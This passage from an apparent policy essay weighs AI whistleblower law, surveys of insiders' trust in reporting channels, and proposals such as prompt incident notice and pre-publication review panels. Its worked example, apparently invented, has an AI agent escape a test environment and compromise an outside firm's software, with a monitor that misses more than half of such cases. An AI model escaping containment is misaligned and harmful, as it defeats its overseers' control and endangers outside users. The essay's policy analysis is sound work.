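Senator Chuck Grassley's AI Whistleblower Protection Act would better protect employees who warn the government, but not those who speak to a newspaper. Sayidali and colleagues think it is unclear whether current law would protect an employee who had foreseen the Hugging Face breakout and had warned a government body. The bill would cover a report of a "substantial and specific" danger, and they note that courts have not read those words in the older law for federal staff as requiring a catastrophe. In June 2026 Grassley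 and Senator Chris Coons also offered nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill. Grassley tried to speed his own bill through the Senate by unanimous consent in late September, but it was still pending on 5 November, according to The Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026).

### Do insiders know and trust the channels?

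A law that steers details towards officials and managers works only if insiders know about those channels and are willing to use them, and there is little evidence on either point.

The most dramatic figure comes from a Movchan Agency survey described in *AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings* (Mousicos, 2026). 82 per cent of AI workers surveyed said they had kept quiet in an internal meeting about a safety, capability or accuracy concern because speaking up felt professionally risky, and 54 per cent said this had happened more than once. Asked why, 42 per cent mentioned fear of being blacklisted by the industry and 40 per cent mentioned fear of losing equity.

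The headline figure is weak evidence. "AI workers" could include many people far from any frontier developer, and the question covers both fears of catastrophe and doubts about, say, an inflated sales claim. People who stay silent in a meeting might also speak up in a private conversation or an anonymous report. The answers about equity are more interesting because they suggest that money can deter people from speaking even to colleagues.

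AIWI, a group that supports insiders at AI companies, has asked more relevant questions in interviews with current and former insiders at frontier developers. *Call on AI Companies*, a post for its campaign on whistleblowing policies, reports that many employees don't know, understand or trust their company's internal reporting system. One insider found it uncomfortable just to ask about the procedures. Another expected "subtle, indirect consequences rather than overt retaliation like termination". The post doesn't give the number of interviews alongside these remarks, and people who agree to talk to a whistleblower group may be unusually worried. The expectation of subtle consequences still deserves attention, because a statute can punish a dismissal far more easily than a dull assignment or a withheld invitation.

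AIWI has also designed an anonymous survey with Coventry University for staff of Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic and Meta. It takes five minutes, with an optional ten-minute extension, and covers which concerns staff could raise, what stops them, how companies evaluate concerns and which channels exist. To exclude impostors, AIWI controls recruitment, asks questions that only staff should be able to answer, and removes contradictory responses. AIWI promises "no metadata collection" but also says it monitors metadata on how people complete the survey, an inconsistency that nervous employees may notice. No results appear to be public yet, and any results will describe volunteers, not a random sample.

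People outside the AI industry may also be unaware of reporting channels. Outten & Golden, a law firm that represents whistleblowers, surveyed more than 1,000 Americans for *National Survey Signals Workplace Ethics Are Near an Inflection Point* (2026). More than 40 per cent were unaware of government whistleblower programmes, and a third would not report misconduct for fear of the consequences. The survey covered Americans in general, so it offers only a rough comparison with AI company insiders.

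Insiders' actions may be better evidence than their survey answers. AIWI has documented 6 named and 16 anonymous cases of insiders raising concerns, and thinks that anonymous disclosure through journalists is now far outpacing public disclosure. It can count only the cases it knows about, so successful internal reports are probably missing. If the pattern is real, it matters for the line between general warnings and technical details. Coxon's name and job gave people a reason to take his opinion seriously. An anonymous source lacks that support and has to offer facts that a reporter can check. Fear of retaliation therefore pushes insiders towards more detail, and towards the recipients whom American law leaves out.

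### Testing the proposed repairs

**Prompt notice without detail** would help most in the invented incident. The company would warn the software firm at once. Within days it would publish a short notice saying that an agent had left a test environment and entered one outside firm's systems, and when a fuller account would follow. Google's Project Zero already announces software flaws in roughly this way. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) similarly proposes that when a research team withholds part of its work as too dangerous, it should publish a log entry listing the categories withheld, the names of the people who approved withholding them, and a date for reconsidering the decision.

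Neither proposal covers insiders, but a legislature could adapt the idea. The law could protect an employee who publicly states the outcome of an incident if the company has published no notice within 30 days of learning about it. She would reveal only what the company should already have announced. Her statement would still be an attention hazard, since attackers would learn that the company's agents can escape. That risk seems small compared with clinics unknowingly using compromised software for five weeks.

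**Withholding details because they are hazardous, rather than because the company owns them,** would change how the design is treated. *Epistemic Norms* would require researchers who want to withhold something to write down who could misuse it, how, and at what scale, then estimate the harm and consider whether redaction or controlled access would be enough. Anyone could write this justification for the method in a few minutes. For the looped layers, the company would have to claim that publication would lead competitors to build models that are harder to monitor, which might be true. If the company could say only that competitors would profit, secrecy would not be justified on public safety grounds.

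Legislatures are unlikely to abolish trade secrets in dangerous technology, and trying would be unwise because companies would write less down. A more modest rule would let a company keep its trade secrets but forbid it to claim that it withholds them for safety. SB 53 already requires roughly this when a developer redacts its safety framework.

**Published lists of what staff may not share** would let the engineer check before speaking. The closest campaign is AIWI's *AI Companies*, which calls on companies to publish their whistleblowing policies but doesn't specifically ask for a list of forbidden subjects. More than 30 organisations and experts support it. The exclusions in Anthropic's agreement with METR come closer to such a list.

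Under Anthropic's list, the engineer would know she could tell METR the outcome and the miss rate but not the design. A list for public statements would have to be longer, and it would help only if staff could share whatever it left out. Otherwise it would work no differently from a list that ended with "any other non-public information". Some companies may resist even the first step. According to Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?*, one AI company answered AIWI's campaign with a cease-and-desist letter.

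**Officials who understand the technology** would be the best people to receive the miss rate and the design. LawAI proposes a hotline or a designated government office for reports about AI risks, ideally in an agency experienced in handling sensitive information about AI security. It also argues that California's Attorney General and Office of Emergency Services need access to specialised expertise. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) raises the possibility of using existing regulators' authority. This would be quicker to arrange but wouldn't by itself provide staff who could read the logs.

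The engineer may not need to hand over the secrets. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests letting employees give an official inspector only a very small amount of information. She could tell an inspector which week's logs to ask for. He could then examine them on the company's machines, under the time-limited and recorded access that *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) recommends for evaluators. This would keep the design within the company and spare her an argument about trade secrets. The inspector would need the legal power to demand the logs and enough knowledge to notice if the company gave him the wrong ones.

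**Review before publication, with a deadline,** is the most ambitious fix. Nobody appears to have proposed it for AI insiders in this form. *Epistemic Norms* describes a committee of the lead researcher, an independent safety reviewer and at least one outside expert, but that committee reviews decisions to withhold research, not insiders' disclosures. *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"* (2025) draws on the history of computer security to argue that a clear, written disclosure process could protect private information and build trust between researchers and AI developers. It also notes that some developers have told researchers to redact their findings, so the company shouldn't be the only reviewer.

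In the example, the engineer would send the panel a draft containing the outcome, the miss rate and the design. The panel might approve the outcome, round the miss rate to "more than half" and remove the looped layers. If the panel didn't reply within ten days, she could publish the outcome anyway. She would leave the method out of the publication whatever the panel did, because a missed deadline doesn't make an attack less dangerous.

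The process should be optional. A compulsory one would let officials or companies delay criticism that contains no secrets, and would remove the freedom that makes the simple line attractive. A voluntary process could serve as a safe harbour: an insider who followed the panel's advice would keep her job and face no lawsuit, while one who ignored it would have only the protection of ordinary law. Participants in the risk-modelling workshop also suggested safe harbours to encourage early disclosure. The panel would need members who were trusted by both the company and its staff, cleared to see the material, available at short notice, and paid enough to read logs for ten days.
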